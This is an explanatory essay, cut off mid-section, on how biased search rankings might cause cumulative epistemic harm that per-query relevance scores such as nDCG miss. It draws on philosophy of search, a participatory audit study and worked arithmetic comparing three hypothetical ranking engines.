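# Cumulative epistemic harm from biased search rankings, and why single-query relevance scores miss it

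## What are biased rankings and epistemic harm?

A search engine takes the words a person types and returns a list of documents, with those it scores as most useful at the top. Nobody can read the whole web, so the order of the list largely determines what people see. Researchers in information retrieval, the branch of computer science that studies search, mostly judge these lists one at a time, by whether the documents near the top are relevant to the words typed. But philosophers and information scientists have worried that a long run of lists, each acceptable by itself, might leave a person with worse beliefs about the world, or with a narrower idea of what there is to believe. This damage is called cumulative epistemic harm, where "epistemic" means relating to knowledge and belief.

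### Queries, rankings and relevance

Suppose Ruth makes a hundred health searches in a year. She looks up her sore back, her son's rash, and whether to take vitamin D. The words she types are a query, and the ordered list she gets back is a ranking. A relevance judgement is a decision about whether a page answers a query. Often a paid assessor makes it, and sometimes engineers infer it from clicks. A relevance score combines these judgements into one number for the whole ranking. The most used score, nDCG, runs from 0 to 1 and gives relevant pages more credit the higher they are placed.

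People rely on a result's position when choosing what to read. Narayanan and De Cremer's *Google Told Me So!* (2022) summarises the research on this position bias, which finds that people spend the longest time on the first result, pay sharply less attention from the second onwards, and favour higher links even when those are plainly less relevant. If Ruth opens two pages per search, she reads two hundred pages in the year, and the engine's ordering influences her choice of nearly all of them.

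The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Search Engines and Ethics* separates three complaints about search engine "bias": that the technology's design favours some values over others, that engines systematically favour some sites, and that their algorithms use no objective criteria. Every ranking is biased in the sense that an engine must filter and order results to be useful, as *Can biased search results change people’s opinions about anything at all?*, a study of how rankings shift opinion, also notes. The legal scholar Eric Goldman goes further and calls search engine bias "necessary and desirable", the ordinary result of editorial judgement. Since every engine prefers some pages, a narrower notion of bias is more useful: skew, a systematic tilt towards certain sources, groups or viewpoints, which can be present even when each result is relevant and accurate.

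### Error and skew

A page that tells Ruth antibiotics cure colds contains an error, but search results can also mislead her when every page is accurate. Suppose companies that sell back treatments wrote every page she opens about her back. The pages describe injections and surgery correctly, but none covers exercise or waiting in any depth. A fact-checker would pass each page and a relevance assessor would mark each one as a good answer, even though the set as a whole favors the treatments the companies sell.

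In *Search Engines, White Ignorance, and the Social Epistemology of Technology*, Habgood-Coote (2024) describes a library shelf marked "Britain" that holds only books about England. Each book may be relevant, accurate and well written, but the shelf still distorts its topic because it leaves out Wales, Scotland and the places Britain colonised. He grants that the shelf will also convey something false about Britain's geography and history. Error and skew therefore overlap somewhat, since a reader can draw a false conclusion from true books. But no single book contains the falsehood, so checking them one by one would not reveal it.

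Both faults appear in the best-known critique of search, Safiya Noble's *Algorithms of Oppression* (2018). Noble found that in 2015 the query "black on white crimes" returned white supremacist sites that hid who ran them and spread false accounts of violent crime. The fault here is error, made worse by the credibility that sites gain from appearing on Google's first page. In 2011 and 2012 the query "Black girls" returned pornographic sites. Those pages need not have asserted anything false, but on Habgood-Coote's reading they mischaracterised the topic, as though Black women were mainly of interest as objects of sexual desire.

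Noble closely read a small set of results, so her book cannot show how many people saw such rankings. When Habgood-Coote repeated the searches in 2022, "Black girls" no longer led mostly to pornography, but pornographic links still appeared on the first page for "Asian girls" and "Latina girls", and the French query "filles noires" returned a roughly even split of pornographic and other sites. He concludes that Google had probably patched the problem rather than fixed it. His check was also only a handful of searches by one person, but it suggests that repairing one query can leave similar queries biased, which matters for someone like Ruth, who never types the same thing twice.

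### When a change of belief is a harm

Epistemic harm is damage to a person's ability to form true, justified and suitably confident beliefs, or to judge whom to trust. In Ruth's year it could take four forms. She could come to believe something false, such as that a sore back usually needs a scan. She could misplace her trust, since after reading enough clinic websites she may see clinics as the natural authority on backs. She could hold a belief, even a true one, with the wrong degree of confidence, because twenty pages that repeat one press release feel like twenty independent sources. Or she could stay unaware that any other perspective exists, which is probably the hardest harm for her to notice because she wouldn't know to look for one.

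All of this can happen even if Ruth reasons well. The Cambridge philosopher Jessie Munton, interviewed for Multiverses' *Why Knowledge is Not Enough*, points out that a belief can fit a person's evidence perfectly when the evidence is badly skewed. Her example is someone who forms a view on vaccination by talking to a person they met in a bakery. Munton also holds that someone whose beliefs are all true can still be prejudiced, through what they attend to and what they ignore. She also distinguishes between two people who look alike from outside because neither ever reads any Africana philosophers. One isn't interested, while the other's library stocks none, so only the second can blame the library.

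A search that changes a reader's belief harms her when two conditions are both met. The selection and order of the pages, rather than the strength of the evidence, must have caused the change, and the change must leave her worse off than before, for example with a false belief or with more confidence than the evidence warrants. Search engines are useful partly because they can change minds. If Ruth learns from a search that antibiotics won't cure her cold and decides not to take them, she is better off. One rough test for harm is to imagine that the reader had instead read a fair sample of what informed people have written on the question. If she would have ended up with the same belief, held just as firmly and for equally good reasons, the biased ranking did not harm that belief.

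Most of the difficulty is in deciding what counts as a "fair sample". *Online Information of Vaccines*, a comparison of what different search engines return on the subject, found that privacy-focused engines often gave more visibility than Google to pages that promote vaccine hesitancy. Under Google's guidelines for its quality raters, top-rated pages on scientific topics should represent the scientific consensus where one exists. This policy is deliberately one-sided and would count as skew in a simple tally of viewpoints, but it almost certainly leaves Ruth better informed than an even split would. The same one-sidedness would be much harder to defend on a question where specialists disagree, such as when to operate on a bad back. Any claim of harm therefore needs a baseline, which could be equal space for each view, space in proportion to the evidence, or space in proportion to who holds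 the view. These baselines lead to different judgements of the same hundred rankings. Experiments on belief change can prove influence by showing that opinion shifts towards the side a ranking favours, but proving harm takes a further argument about the truth or the evidence.

### Three senses of "cumulative"

People who call the harm cumulative may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often no evidence for the others.

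The simplest model of accumulation is additive. Suppose each skewed search raises Ruth's confidence in surgery by a fifth of a percentage point, far too little to detect. If none of the effect fades, a hundred searches raise it by twenty points. Whether beliefs behave this way is an open empirical question, since the early effects might wear off before the later ones occur, or the first few searches might cause all of the change.

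Harm can also accumulate through conditioning, where earlier results change how a person responds to later ones. After fifty satisfying searches, Ruth may stop checking who wrote a page. She may also start using the clinics' vocabulary in her queries, which brings back more clinic pages. *All Eyes on the Ranker* (2026) hints at the trust effect. It reports on three workshops in which participants examined results from several ranking models for harms. Participants raised epistemic and social harms that audits of the output alone tend to miss, but they overlooked other problems when a system had earned their trust or accustomed them to look for certain ones. The workshops lasted only hours, so this finding is at best suggestive about a year of ordinary use.

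The remaining sense is harm in the pattern across many rankings. A list of ten results has to leave out almost everything written about backs, so it means very little if one list has no patients' own accounts. It means more if all hundred lists have none, and you can't see this from any single ranking. The pattern exists even if nothing builds up in Ruth's mind. The "Britain" shelf has the same structure, since no single book on it is at fault.

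An experiment might find that ten skewed searches move opinion no further than one does. That would be strong evidence against additive harm but not against pattern harm, which concerns what Ruth never came across rather than how far her opinion moved. Conversely, researchers could use a complete log of her searches to confirm that a perspective never appeared, but they could not infer her beliefs from it, because her doctor may have told her about that perspective.

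### What a good search engine owes its users

Satisfying the user is the obvious standard for a search engine, but much of the philosophy of search is about why that might not be enough. By that standard, Ruth has no grievance, because she got relevant answers and was content with them.

Munton (2022), in *Answering machines*, accepts that we can judge a search engine by its users' goals and by moral or political norms, but claims that epistemic norms also apply, regardless of what users want. By changing which information is easy to reach, engines affect how a whole society inquires and shape what she calls "our collective imagination" and the categories it works with. An engine could therefore please each of its users and still do badly by these norms. Munton is less sure what doing well would involve. In the Multiverses interview, she wants a shared landscape of information that challenges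 people's assumptions, but worries that identical results for everybody would fail those with unusual interests. Her tentative answer is to give users control, with a slider for how widely the engine searches, and to let them see what others in their community are reading, including the poor material.

Narayanan and De Cremer observe that searchers read only the first few links, which often agree with each other, so in practice people treat a list of hundreds of pages as a single assertion, "Google told me so." They call this "bent testimony", a term Regina Rini used for sharing news on social media, where it is unclear whether passing a story on amounts to vouching for it. It is similarly unclear whether ranking a page highly amounts to vouching for it, and Google adds to the confusion by describing its results sometimes as useful and sometimes as trustworthy. Narayanan and De Cremer argue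 that people treat the algorithm as if it testifies, not that it really does, and that people should therefore hold it to the standards they apply to any other informant. Someone who consults the same friend every week keeps some track of how often the friend is wrong. Over thousands of searches, they think, people instead trust Google as easily as they would trust a stranger they will never ask again.

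Others reject the testimony model. *Evaluating Google as an Epistemic Tool*, a 2012 Institute of Network Cultures commentary on work by the philosopher Thomas Simpson, objected to treating the search engine as a surrogate expert. Munton thinks testimony involves a relation between two people, which is missing when a person uses a search engine. Habgood-Coote finds the model strained because most queries are not questions and people do not answer questions with ranked lists. He prefers to see an engine as a system for classifying information, like a library's, which can fail by distorting a subject even when it conveys no falsehood. He ties the failures that Noble documented to what the philosopher Charles Mills called white ignorance, a social system that produces misperceptions and so helps keep a racial hierarchy in place. Noble emphasizes advertising more, and argues that commercial engines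 present advertisers' interests as credible information. On either account, correcting the results of individual queries does not address the underlying cause.

Haider and Rödl (2023), in *Google Search and the creation of ignorance*, also study ignorance, using four short cases about the climate crisis. In one, anxious people avoid the information. In another, a person's choice of search terms determines what they find. In the third, query suggestions steer people towards "data voids", gaps in the available content that manipulators can exploit, as Data & Society's *Making Sense of Data Voids* describes. The fourth is the closest to Ruth's situation, and The Conversation's *Internet search results could be increasing your carbon emissions* gives an everyday example of it. Someone who types "Berlin Stockholm" gets flights first and has to scroll down for trains. The flights are real and relevant,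 but they also make flying look like the normal way to go. The researchers who describe this call their work conceptual and have not measured its effect on anybody's travel. Haider and Rödl also assign responsibility more widely than Noble does, arguing that content producers and users help to create and maintain the ignorance along with Google.

These positions differ on what Ruth could fairly ask for. If the problem is that she treats the top result as an informant's word, she can do much to fix it herself by scrolling further or trying a second engine. If the problem is in the classification, scepticism about individual pages will not help her much, because the pages are fine. Goldman expected personalised results to ease the problem, since there would no longer be a single winner for each query. Personalisation might spread attention more evenly across websites, but it does not protect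 a person whose own results all lean the same way. *Whose Relevance?* (2022), which starts from Google's handling of Covid-19 misinformation, proposes that researchers consider societal relevance alongside relevance to the user. It does not specify who would judge what is relevant to a society, so the baseline problem recurs on a larger scale.

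## Where does the claim of cumulative harm come from?

Most of the arguments so far come from philosophers and information scientists. The most direct evidence that search users themselves recognise a cumulative harm comes from *All Eyes on the Ranker*, by Anna Marie Rezk and colleagues at the universities of Glasgow and Strathclyde. After three workshops, the researchers wrote that participants had identified an epistemic harm in consistently seeing Western-centric sources across multiple queries, which the researchers called "a cumulative effect invisible in single-query relevance scores".

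The idea of cumulative harm predates the Glasgow workshops. Rezk and colleagues suggest in their introduction that search harms "may" arise cumulatively, citing Noble among others. *Can You Tell Me?* (2026), on designing assistants for people who search online, states in half a sentence, with one citation, that repeated exposure to a perspective makes people more likely to adopt it. The workshops are more interesting than a passing citation because researchers showed participants rankings and recorded their objections.

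### Audits by users

In participatory auditing, the people whom a system affects set the standards and judge the system against them, whereas in an ordinary audit of a search engine, experts send it queries and analyse the results. The practice builds on what Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021) called "everyday algorithm auditing", in which ordinary users catch faults that experts have missed. Twitter users, for instance, suspected that the site's image-cropping tool favoured white faces over Black ones, and tested it together by posting pictures and comparing the crops.

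DeVos, Dhabalia and colleagues (2022), in *Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing*, asked 23 people to look for harmful bias in Google Images and then to keep a diary of such cases for 14 days. Participants submitted 160 reports, 74 from everyday use and 86 from deliberately looking for bias. They usually found the biases the researchers expected and often found more, but they relied heavily on their own experience and did not always agree. After searching for "beautiful woman", one participant thought every race was represented, while another saw nobody with a different skin tone.

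Seven of the 23 participants treated search results as evidence about the world. One saw mostly women in a set of pictures and concluded that the work must be "a predominantly women's field". A skewed ranking could produce a false belief in roughly this way. But the participant's conclusion may have been true, and DeVos and colleagues did not test whether the participant continued to believe it.

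Other researchers have since built tools for this kind of work. *WeAudit* (2025) describes one for people who audit image generators. According to *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), its users found subtle, otherwise overlooked failures over several weeks. Rezk and colleagues applied the approach to ranked text results on a search engine they had built.

### The Glasgow workshops

They recruited through posters and mailing lists on campus, chose 21 of 32 applicants, and paid each £40. The groups of four, nine and eight people met for two and a half hours each in November and December 2025. Seventeen of the 21 were under 35. Most were students or researchers, though a retired educator and an analytics manager also took part.

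The search engine covered a snapshot of English Wikipedia and had two rankers. BM25 ranks pages by how well their words match those in the query. MonoT5, a neural model, reorders BM25's top hundred pages by meaning. Because the researchers controlled both the collection and the rankers, they could compare two orderings of the same pages and tamper with one, which they couldn't have done on Google.

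Each session began with a practice audit of TikTok against the EU's Digital Services Act. The group then looked through a live Wikipedia search for "chemist", and the facilitators asked whether anything was missing. Next, participants wrote on post-it notes what mattered to them in search results. Four search tasks followed:

1. Participants typed "famous doctor" and saw BM25's top ten.
2. They typed the same query and saw MonoT5's top ten.
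3. They repeated the query with extra controls, including a switch between the two rankers, filters by country, and an "auto-fairness" function that evened out representation.
4. They typed "Tylenol", the brand name of a painkiller, and saw MonoT5's top five.

After the tasks, participants marked up screenshots and stuck notes on a diagram of the search pipeline to show where they wanted more information or control. Each group then filled in a matrix with the consequences of search as rows and the qualities they had named at the start as columns.

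The opening exercises affect how much the later comments can show. The facilitators' prompt for the post-its listed fairness, unbiased ranking, accuracy, transparency and relevance, so it is not very surprising that participants most often wrote down relevance, lack of bias and accuracy as their standards. The "chemist" search had also drawn attention to how few women and ethnic minorities appeared among the biographies, just before everyone searched for doctors. The exercise was meant to prime people to think critically, so what they noticed afterwards is good evidence of what people can see after being taught to look, but much weaker evidence of what they would notice at home.

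### A perfect score and a narrow list

As the researchers intended, BM25 did badly on "famous doctor", scoring 0.09 on nDCG, because it matched the words rather than the idea. MonoT5 scored the maximum of 1, and participants agreed that its list was much better. They also noticed who was on the list, and one note from the second workshop read: "All dead? All men? Mostly, but not all European."

Both observations can be right. A relevance assessor asks whether a page is about a famous doctor, and a biography of a dead European man passes that test as easily as any other. Rezk alone judged the top hundred results, by hand. Another assessor might have defined "famous" differently and lowered the perfect score, but hardly by enough to close the gap between 0.09 and 1. The query does exaggerate the contrast, since the researchers picked it to be hard for a keyword ranker. On "Tylenol" the scores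 were much closer, at 0.93 for MonoT5 and 0.8 for BM25.

It is harder to say where the skew came from. If nearly all the famous doctors on English Wikipedia are European men, MonoT5 reproduced a skew already in the collection, and perhaps in history, but if they make up half, MonoT5 added skew of its own. Rezk and colleagues don't report the proportion. One participant raised the same difficulty with a pie chart, saying you can't tell whether 20 is a lot until you know what 100 looks like. Another said that filtering the results was like "adding tape to fix a problem that occurred much earlier".

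Even after seeing the skew, participants mostly thought the ranker, MonoT5, was working as intended. They objected to what it left out but did not come to distrust it.

### The planted biography

For the "Tylenol" task, the researchers planted an irrelevant biography, normally ranked 17th, in the top five results. The instructions told participants to read all five snippets carefully, but not that anyone had altered the list. Participants accepted the list at first, and one called the results "quite relevant". They grew suspicious only after facilitators prompted them several times to look more closely.

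Rezk and colleagues attribute this to the trust people had developed in MonoT5 during the earlier tasks, which made them scrutinize it less even though they had come to audit it. If so, the effect accumulated through conditioning over roughly an afternoon.

But no comparison group saw the "Tylenol" list without doing the earlier tasks. People may skim a list of five results anyway. They may have been tired, since this task always came last. The interface had also labelled MonoT5 "AI-Powered Ranking" in the third task, which may have impressed them.

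Experiments with chatbots give some reason to doubt that the trust had to be earned. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with an assistant that argued for an assigned answer. Reliance was high from the first conversations and fell only when people learned that the assistant had been wrong. When participants never learned the right answers, an assistant that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for one that was always right.

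The finding may not carry over from conversations to ranked lists. If it does, the Glasgow participants might have accepted the planted page just as readily at the start of the session. Long-term use would then do harm mainly because users don't get the corrections that would lower their trust, and less because repeated searches raise it. That is plausible for someone like Ruth, who rarely finds out whether a health page was right.

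*Verification Without Distrust* (Pyae, 2026) surveyed 153 frequent chatbot users and found almost no correlation (0.01) between how far they trusted the answers and whether they double-checked them before acting. About two thirds said they did double-check. This doesn't refute the Glasgow finding, because Pyae compared different people once rather than the same person before and after a run of good results. The survey also used only one question for each attitude and relied on self-reports, and the Glasgow participants would quite possibly have described themselves as careful readers too.

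### What the participants counted as harm

From the notes and transcripts, Rezk and colleagues built a taxonomy of four kinds of impact:

- **Epistemic** impacts include misinformation, confirmation bias, misplaced trust and the effort of judging whether a source is credible.
- **Representational** impacts concern who is visible, and include missing minority perspectives and results that are all alike.
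- **Infrastructural** impacts come from how the system is built and run, such as documents of unknown origin, a lack of any way to complain, and power concentrated in a few companies.
- **Downstream social** impacts include political polarisation, reinforced stereotypes and the exclusion of marginalised views.

They also counted how often each concern came up.

| Theme | Concerns, with number of mentions |
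|---|---|
| Expectations of search results | relevance 22; lack of bias 15; accuracy 12; user control 9 |
| Authority of neural rankings | apparent grasp of meaning 19; undetected manipulation and misplaced trust 18; recognising the weakness once shown it 11 |
| Transparency and recourse | wish for control 20; origin of the documents 18; ways to report problems 9 |
| Impacts of search | perspective bias that reduces diversity 9; misinformation that erodes trust 7; concentrated power that reduces diversity 7 |

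The claim about Western-centric sources fits best under perspective bias, which accounts for nine of the 176 mentions. Its example is a note reading "Biasing results towards Western/English culture". None of the 13 concerns is about repeatedly meeting the same kind of source across searches. The closest match is "systemic patterns of visibility", which the taxonomy lists as a representational impact rather than an epistemic one.

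The concern can be important even though it came up only nine times. The researchers used reflexive thematic analysis, a way of interpreting interviews and notes that Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke developed. In *Supporting best practice in reflexive thematic analysis reporting in Palliative Medicine*, Braun and Clarke (2024) describe themes as patterns that researchers actively create from the material, and they think it is a mistake to fault such work for small samples. Under their approach, frequency also does not equal importance, so a remark that one person makes once can be the most important. *Sheep fatigue during transport*, an unrelated study that uses the same method, follows this rule by not counting its themes. For the same reason, nobody can use the nine mentions to estimate how common the concern is, especially as one talkative participant could have made several of them.

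### From skew to accumulation

The participants typed two different queries in the session and watched a third. "Famous doctor" and "chemist" could reveal cultural bias in the biographies, but "Tylenol" offered little scope for it, and every result came from a single website. Under those conditions, participants probably could not have consistently encountered Western-centric sources across multiple queries. More likely, they were drawing on years of searching elsewhere. Rezk and colleagues do say that people related what they saw to their own lives.

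That testimony has some value. Someone who has used search engines for twenty years has seen far more rankings than any workshop could show them, and may have noticed a real pattern. But people can remember that their results lean Western without knowing whether their beliefs have narrowed as a result. Those whose view of the world had narrowed would have trouble recognizing it. The participants who complained about Western bias had noticed it, so they were, if anything, less affected by it than others.

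The workshops establish that people can recognise something they consider harmful in a ranking with a perfect relevance score, but not that the harm accumulates over many such rankings. To show that, the researchers would have had to measure beliefs, trust or awareness of other perspectives at least twice, with a known amount of searching in between. They held one session per group, chose the queries themselves, and did not measure beliefs over time. They acknowledge that the setting was artificial and that the queries may not have matched what participants wanted to know.

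Rezk and colleagues also believe that participatory audits bring out harms that expert audits mostly miss, but they did not test this by running an expert audit of the same rankings. *Queering the Audits* (2026), an account of a participatory audit by 16 conference attendees, acknowledges the same limitation in its own method. The Glasgow case gives a specific reason to doubt the claim. Its Wikipedia snapshot came from the TREC Fair Ranking Track, a research evaluation that scores how fairly rankings distribute exposure among pages about different social groups. An expert could probably have used the track's tools to measure the tilt towards European men without asking anyone.

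Users and experts may still be good at different parts of the job. The University of Glasgow's *New research could empower non-experts to help create trustworthy AI applications* (2026) describes a related project in which 17 people without AI expertise audited two tools, one for healthcare and one for child psychology. They identified potential problems easily but struggled to say how to measure them. Existing fairness metrics can also differ from people's perceptions. In *Exploring “Just Noticeable” Group Fairness in Rankings*, Alkhathlan, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) collected more than 170,000 judgements of ranked lists and found cases where the two disagreed.

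The "famous doctor" result also shows a different limitation of relevance scores from the one in the cumulative claim. MonoT5 scored perfectly despite a gender skew within a single ranking, which another per-query measure could have caught by counting the men and women in the top ten. The cumulative claim is about omissions that recur from one query to the next.

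## What does a relevance score leave out?

*All Eyes on the Ranker* reports a perfect score for a narrow list of doctors, and the calculation is correct. A relevance score depends on only some facts about a search. The arithmetic shows which ones, and how three search engines could treat someone like Ruth very differently over a year and still earn identical scores.

### How nDCG works

Järvelin and Kekäläinen (2002), in *Cumulated Gain-Based Evaluation of IR Techniques*, started from two observations about people reading search results. A highly relevant page is worth more to the reader than a marginally relevant one, and any page is worth less the lower it appears, because the reader is less likely to reach it.

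An assessor first grades each page, say from 0 for irrelevant to 3 for highly relevant. The next step is to divide each grade by the base-2 logarithm of the page's rank plus one, and add up the results. The sum is the discounted cumulative gain, or DCG. For a list of ten pages:

DCG = grade₁/log₂(2) + grade₂/log₂(3) + … + grade₁₀/log₂(11)

The first page keeps its whole grade, because log₂(2) is 1. The third keeps half of its grade and the tenth keeps 29%.

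A DCG of 8 might be excellent for an obscure query and poor for a common one. Järvelin and Kekäläinen therefore divided each list's DCG by that of the best possible list, which has all the 3s at the top, then all the 2s, and so on. The result is called normalised DCG, or nDCG. Their sample list, with grades 3, 2, 3, 0, 0, 1, 2, 2, 3, 0, has a DCG of 8.32. Their sample ideal list, with grades 3, 3, 3, 2, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1, has a DCG of 9.98, so the nDCG is 0.83. To score a whole search engine, researchers average the nDCG over every query in a test set.

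Versions of the formula differ slightly. The 2002 original leaves the first two ranks undiscounted and gives 0.81 for the same list. The formula in *Joint Upper & Lower Bound Normalization for IR Evaluation* (2022) raises two to the power of each grade and then subtracts one, so a 3 counts seven times as much as a 1. When assessors mark pages only as relevant or irrelevant, it gives the same result as the plain formula.

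The discounts also describe an imaginary reader. Chen and Sakai (2023), in *A Meta-Evaluation of C/W/L/A Metrics*, set out the model of browsing behind DCG. In it, 63% of people who look at the first result go on to the second, and 96% of those who reach the ninth go on to the tenth. Scaled so that they add up to 100%, the discounts become the share of a reader's attention that each place receives:

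| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discount | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Share of attention (%) | 22.0 | 13.9 | 11.0 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 7.8 | 7.3 | 6.9 | 6.6 | 6.4 |

### Where the method comes from

Scoring rankings against prepared judgements is much older than nDCG. Cyril Cleverdon developed the method at Cranfield in England in the 1960s to compare ways of indexing research papers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run a similar yearly evaluation, called TREC, since 1991.

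*Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (Soboroff, 2024) describes how TREC works. The organisers choose a fixed collection of documents and a set of topics, each describing something a person might want to know. Research groups run their search systems on the topics and send in their results. The organisers combine the top results from every system into a pool, and the person who invented the topic reads the pool and decides which documents are relevant. A typical task takes a team of six assessors two to four weeks. The documents, topics and judgements together make up a test collection, which anyone can use to score a new ranker without consulting any searchers.

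*One-Shot Labeling for Automatic Relevance Estimation* (2023) describes the Cranfield method as a cheaper alternative to a user study. It is also easier to repeat. Balog and Zhai (2024), in *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems*, point out that people in a user study learn from their first attempt, so the same person won't behave the same way twice. Experiments on a live search engine can't include a system that nobody has deployed yet. A test collection gives the same answer every time, which makes it very good for comparing how well two rankers put relevant pages near the top. In the slides *Philosophy of IR Evaluation*, NIST researcher Voorhees defends the method partly because many techniques that researchers developed this way went on to improve working search systems.

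### What drops out of the calculation

Information is first lost when assessors judge each document by itself. This assumes, as Voorhees notes, that one document's relevance does not depend on the others and that all relevant documents are equally desirable. If ten websites reprint the same press release about back surgery and each reprint answers Ruth's query, a list of all ten scores 1.

Assessors score each page as if its value didn't depend on which pages the reader had already read, which saves a great deal of work. Ten documents can be ranked in 3,628,800 different orders, but ten judgements are enough to score every order. Without this assumption, assessors would have to judge sequences of pages, and the collection would be far too expensive to build.

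The ideal list also limits what the score can measure, because researchers can only build it from documents that they have and know to be relevant. As Soboroff puts it, an evaluation measures a system "with respect to the answer key, not with respect to the universe". Suppose Ruth's results never include patients' own accounts of living with a bad back. If the collection holds no such accounts, the ideal list has none either, and their absence doesn't lower the engine's score. Even if the collection holds hundreds and assessors have judged them all relevant, the score doesn't fall as long as ten equally relevant clinic pages fill her results.

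Including patients' accounts can even lower an engine's score. If none of the original systems ranked these accounts highly, they fall outside the pool of judged documents, and *One-Shot Labeling for Automatic Relevance Estimation* explains that documents outside the pool count as irrelevant. If a new engine replaced the third result in a perfect list with one of these accounts, its nDCG would fall from 1 to 0.89.

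TREC's organisers take bias in the pool seriously, and Voorhees calls it a much worse fault than incompleteness, but by bias they mean unfairness to search systems. Researchers test for it by checking whether a system that did not contribute to the pool gets a lower score than it deserves, and Voorhees reports that TREC's main collections pass. If every system misses the same perspective, the test will not detect the omission, because no system is at a disadvantage.

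The score is also calculated afresh for each query. Järvelin and Kekäläinen discounted lower results partly because a reader has already learned something from the pages above them, but the discount applies only within a single list. If one clinic's page comes top for ten of Ruth's searches, it gets its full grade all ten times, even though she learned what was on it the first time.

Finally, averaging over queries removes any record of who asked what. In *Distributionally-Informed Recommender System Evaluation*, Ekstrand, Carterette and Diaz (2023) object that averaging treats users as interchangeable and ignores change over time. They tested three recommendation methods on 1,500 users. The best had a mean score of 0.061 but a median of only 0.021. The simplest, which recommends whatever is popular, had a mean of 0.035 but a median of about zero. In both cases, a minority of well-served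 users raised the mean. Their recommendations include reporting the whole distribution of scores and grouping scores by user. This would help a great deal in finding people whom an engine serves badly, but it would not help Ruth, because her scores are all perfect.

### Three search engines with perfect scores

Suppose every query returns ten equally relevant pages, five from group A and five from group B. For Ruth, A might be clinics that sell back treatments and B might be public hospitals. If each page has a grade of 1, the DCG is 4.54 in any order. The ideal DCG is also 4.54, so all 252 ways to arrange five As and five Bs get a perfect nDCG of 1.

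Now compare three engines:

- **System S** always puts the five A pages first.
- **System T** tosses a coin for each query to decide which group goes first.
- **System U** tosses a coin once for each user, and puts the winning group first in all of that user's searches.

According to the table of discounts, the first five places get 64.9% of a reader's attention and the last five get 35.1%. After 100 queries, A has received 64.9% of readers' total attention under S.

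Under T, the tosses mostly cancel out. A's share on any one query is 14.9 percentage points above or below 50%, but averaging over 100 independent tosses divides that spread by 10, the square root of 100. Ruth therefore ends the year at about 50%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and about 95 in 100 users of T end up between 47% and 53%.

Under U, A's share of Ruth's attention is either 64.9% or 35.1%, and more searching never brings it closer to 50%. Half of U's users spend the year reading mostly A and the other half mostly B.

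The exact figure depends on the discount. Another common measure, rank-biased precision, assumes that a reader moves from each result to the next with the same probability. If that probability is 0.8, the top five places hold 75.3% of attention. If Ruth opens only the top two results each time, she reads 200 pages from A and none from B under S. Under T she reads about 100 from each. Under U she reads 200 from one group and none from the other.

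Each of the three engines has a plausible real counterpart, although real engines don't toss coins. S resembles a ranker with a slight, consistent bias towards something A's pages have in common, such as length or polish. Both Glasgow rankers were deterministic, meaning they always returned the same order for the same query, and Rezk and colleagues note that such rankers can amplify small differences between documents. U resembles an engine that personalises results based on a user's first few clicks and never updates that personalisation. An engineer would get T by breaking ties at random.

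### Which scores can tell them apart?

A relevance score can't distinguish the three engines, because it is 1 for every list. A score that also penalises repetition does no better. Balog and Zhai describe one called α-nDCG, which gives a page less credit if it repeats what the pages above it cover. If each further page from a group gets half the credit of the one before, the ideal list alternates between A and B, and a list with either group on top scores 0.91. Lopsided lists now score lower, but the reduction is the same for all three engines.

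*Evaluation Metrics for Measuring Bias in Search Engine Results* (Gezici, Lipani and colleagues, 2022) measures bias directly by computing a score like DCG for each side of a controversy and subtracting one from the other. With A first, the difference is 2.95 − 1.60 = 1.35, and with B first it is −1.35. Dividing by the total discount of 4.54 gives +0.30 and −0.30, the difference between the two groups' shares of attention. The paper averages these scores across queries in two ways. The mean bias keeps the signs, so a tilt towards A on one query cancels a tilt towards B on another. The mean absolute bias drops the signs, which prevents this cancelling but hides which side an engine favours.

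| Measure | S (A always first) | T (toss per query) | U (toss per user) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean nDCG | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mean α-nDCG | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Mean absolute bias | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Mean signed bias, all queries together | +0.30 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Mean signed bias, each user separately | +0.30 for everyone | about 0 for nearly everyone | +0.30 for half, −0.30 for half |

Signed bias averaged over all queries detects S but misses U, because the users who mostly see A cancel out those who mostly see B. Only the last row distinguishes all three.

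A cleverer score for single rankings wouldn't change this. Any score computed from one list has some value a when A comes first and some value b when B comes first. Averaged over many users, the score is a for S and halfway between a and b for both T and U. The average therefore can't distinguish T from U, and it can distinguish S from the other two only if a and b differ. Looking at the individual scores doesn't help either, because under both T and U about half are a and half are b. For a single query by a new user, T and U behave identically. They differ only in whether Ruth's second search repeats the order of her first, and a record that treats each search separately doesn't contain that information.

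The same argument applies to the more detailed bias scores that Draws, Roy and colleagues (2023) offer in *Viewpoint Diversity in Search Results*. They label each page on a seven-point scale from strongly opposing a proposal to strongly supporting it. One score, from −1 to 1, measures which side a list favours near the top. If A's pages all strongly support the proposal and B's all strongly oppose it, a list with A first scores +0.76 and its mirror image scores −0.76. Another score, from 0 to 1, measures how unevenly a list covers the seven positions and is the same for both lists. These scores describe a single list in much more detail than nDCG does, but averaging them over everybody would still hide U.

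Cancellation is also a practical problem. Gezici and colleagues collected Google and Bing news results on 57 controversial topics and found no significant bias for or against the proposals in the queries. They then relabelled the pages as liberal or conservative, so that a page supporting legal abortion counted as liberal and one supporting the Cuba embargo counted as conservative. With these labels, both engines favoured the same political side. The pages and their order were the same, so whether a skew appeared depended on which labels were averaged. The study also used results without personalisation, so a pattern like U's could not have appeared in its data.

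### When a record for each user is enough

Keeping a signed score for each user requires a label for the group or viewpoint of every page and a log of which person saw which list, and a test collection has neither. Whether that record is enough to measure harm depends on how the harm builds up.

Under the additive model, Ruth's total signed score determines how far her beliefs have moved, and an auditor needs nothing else.

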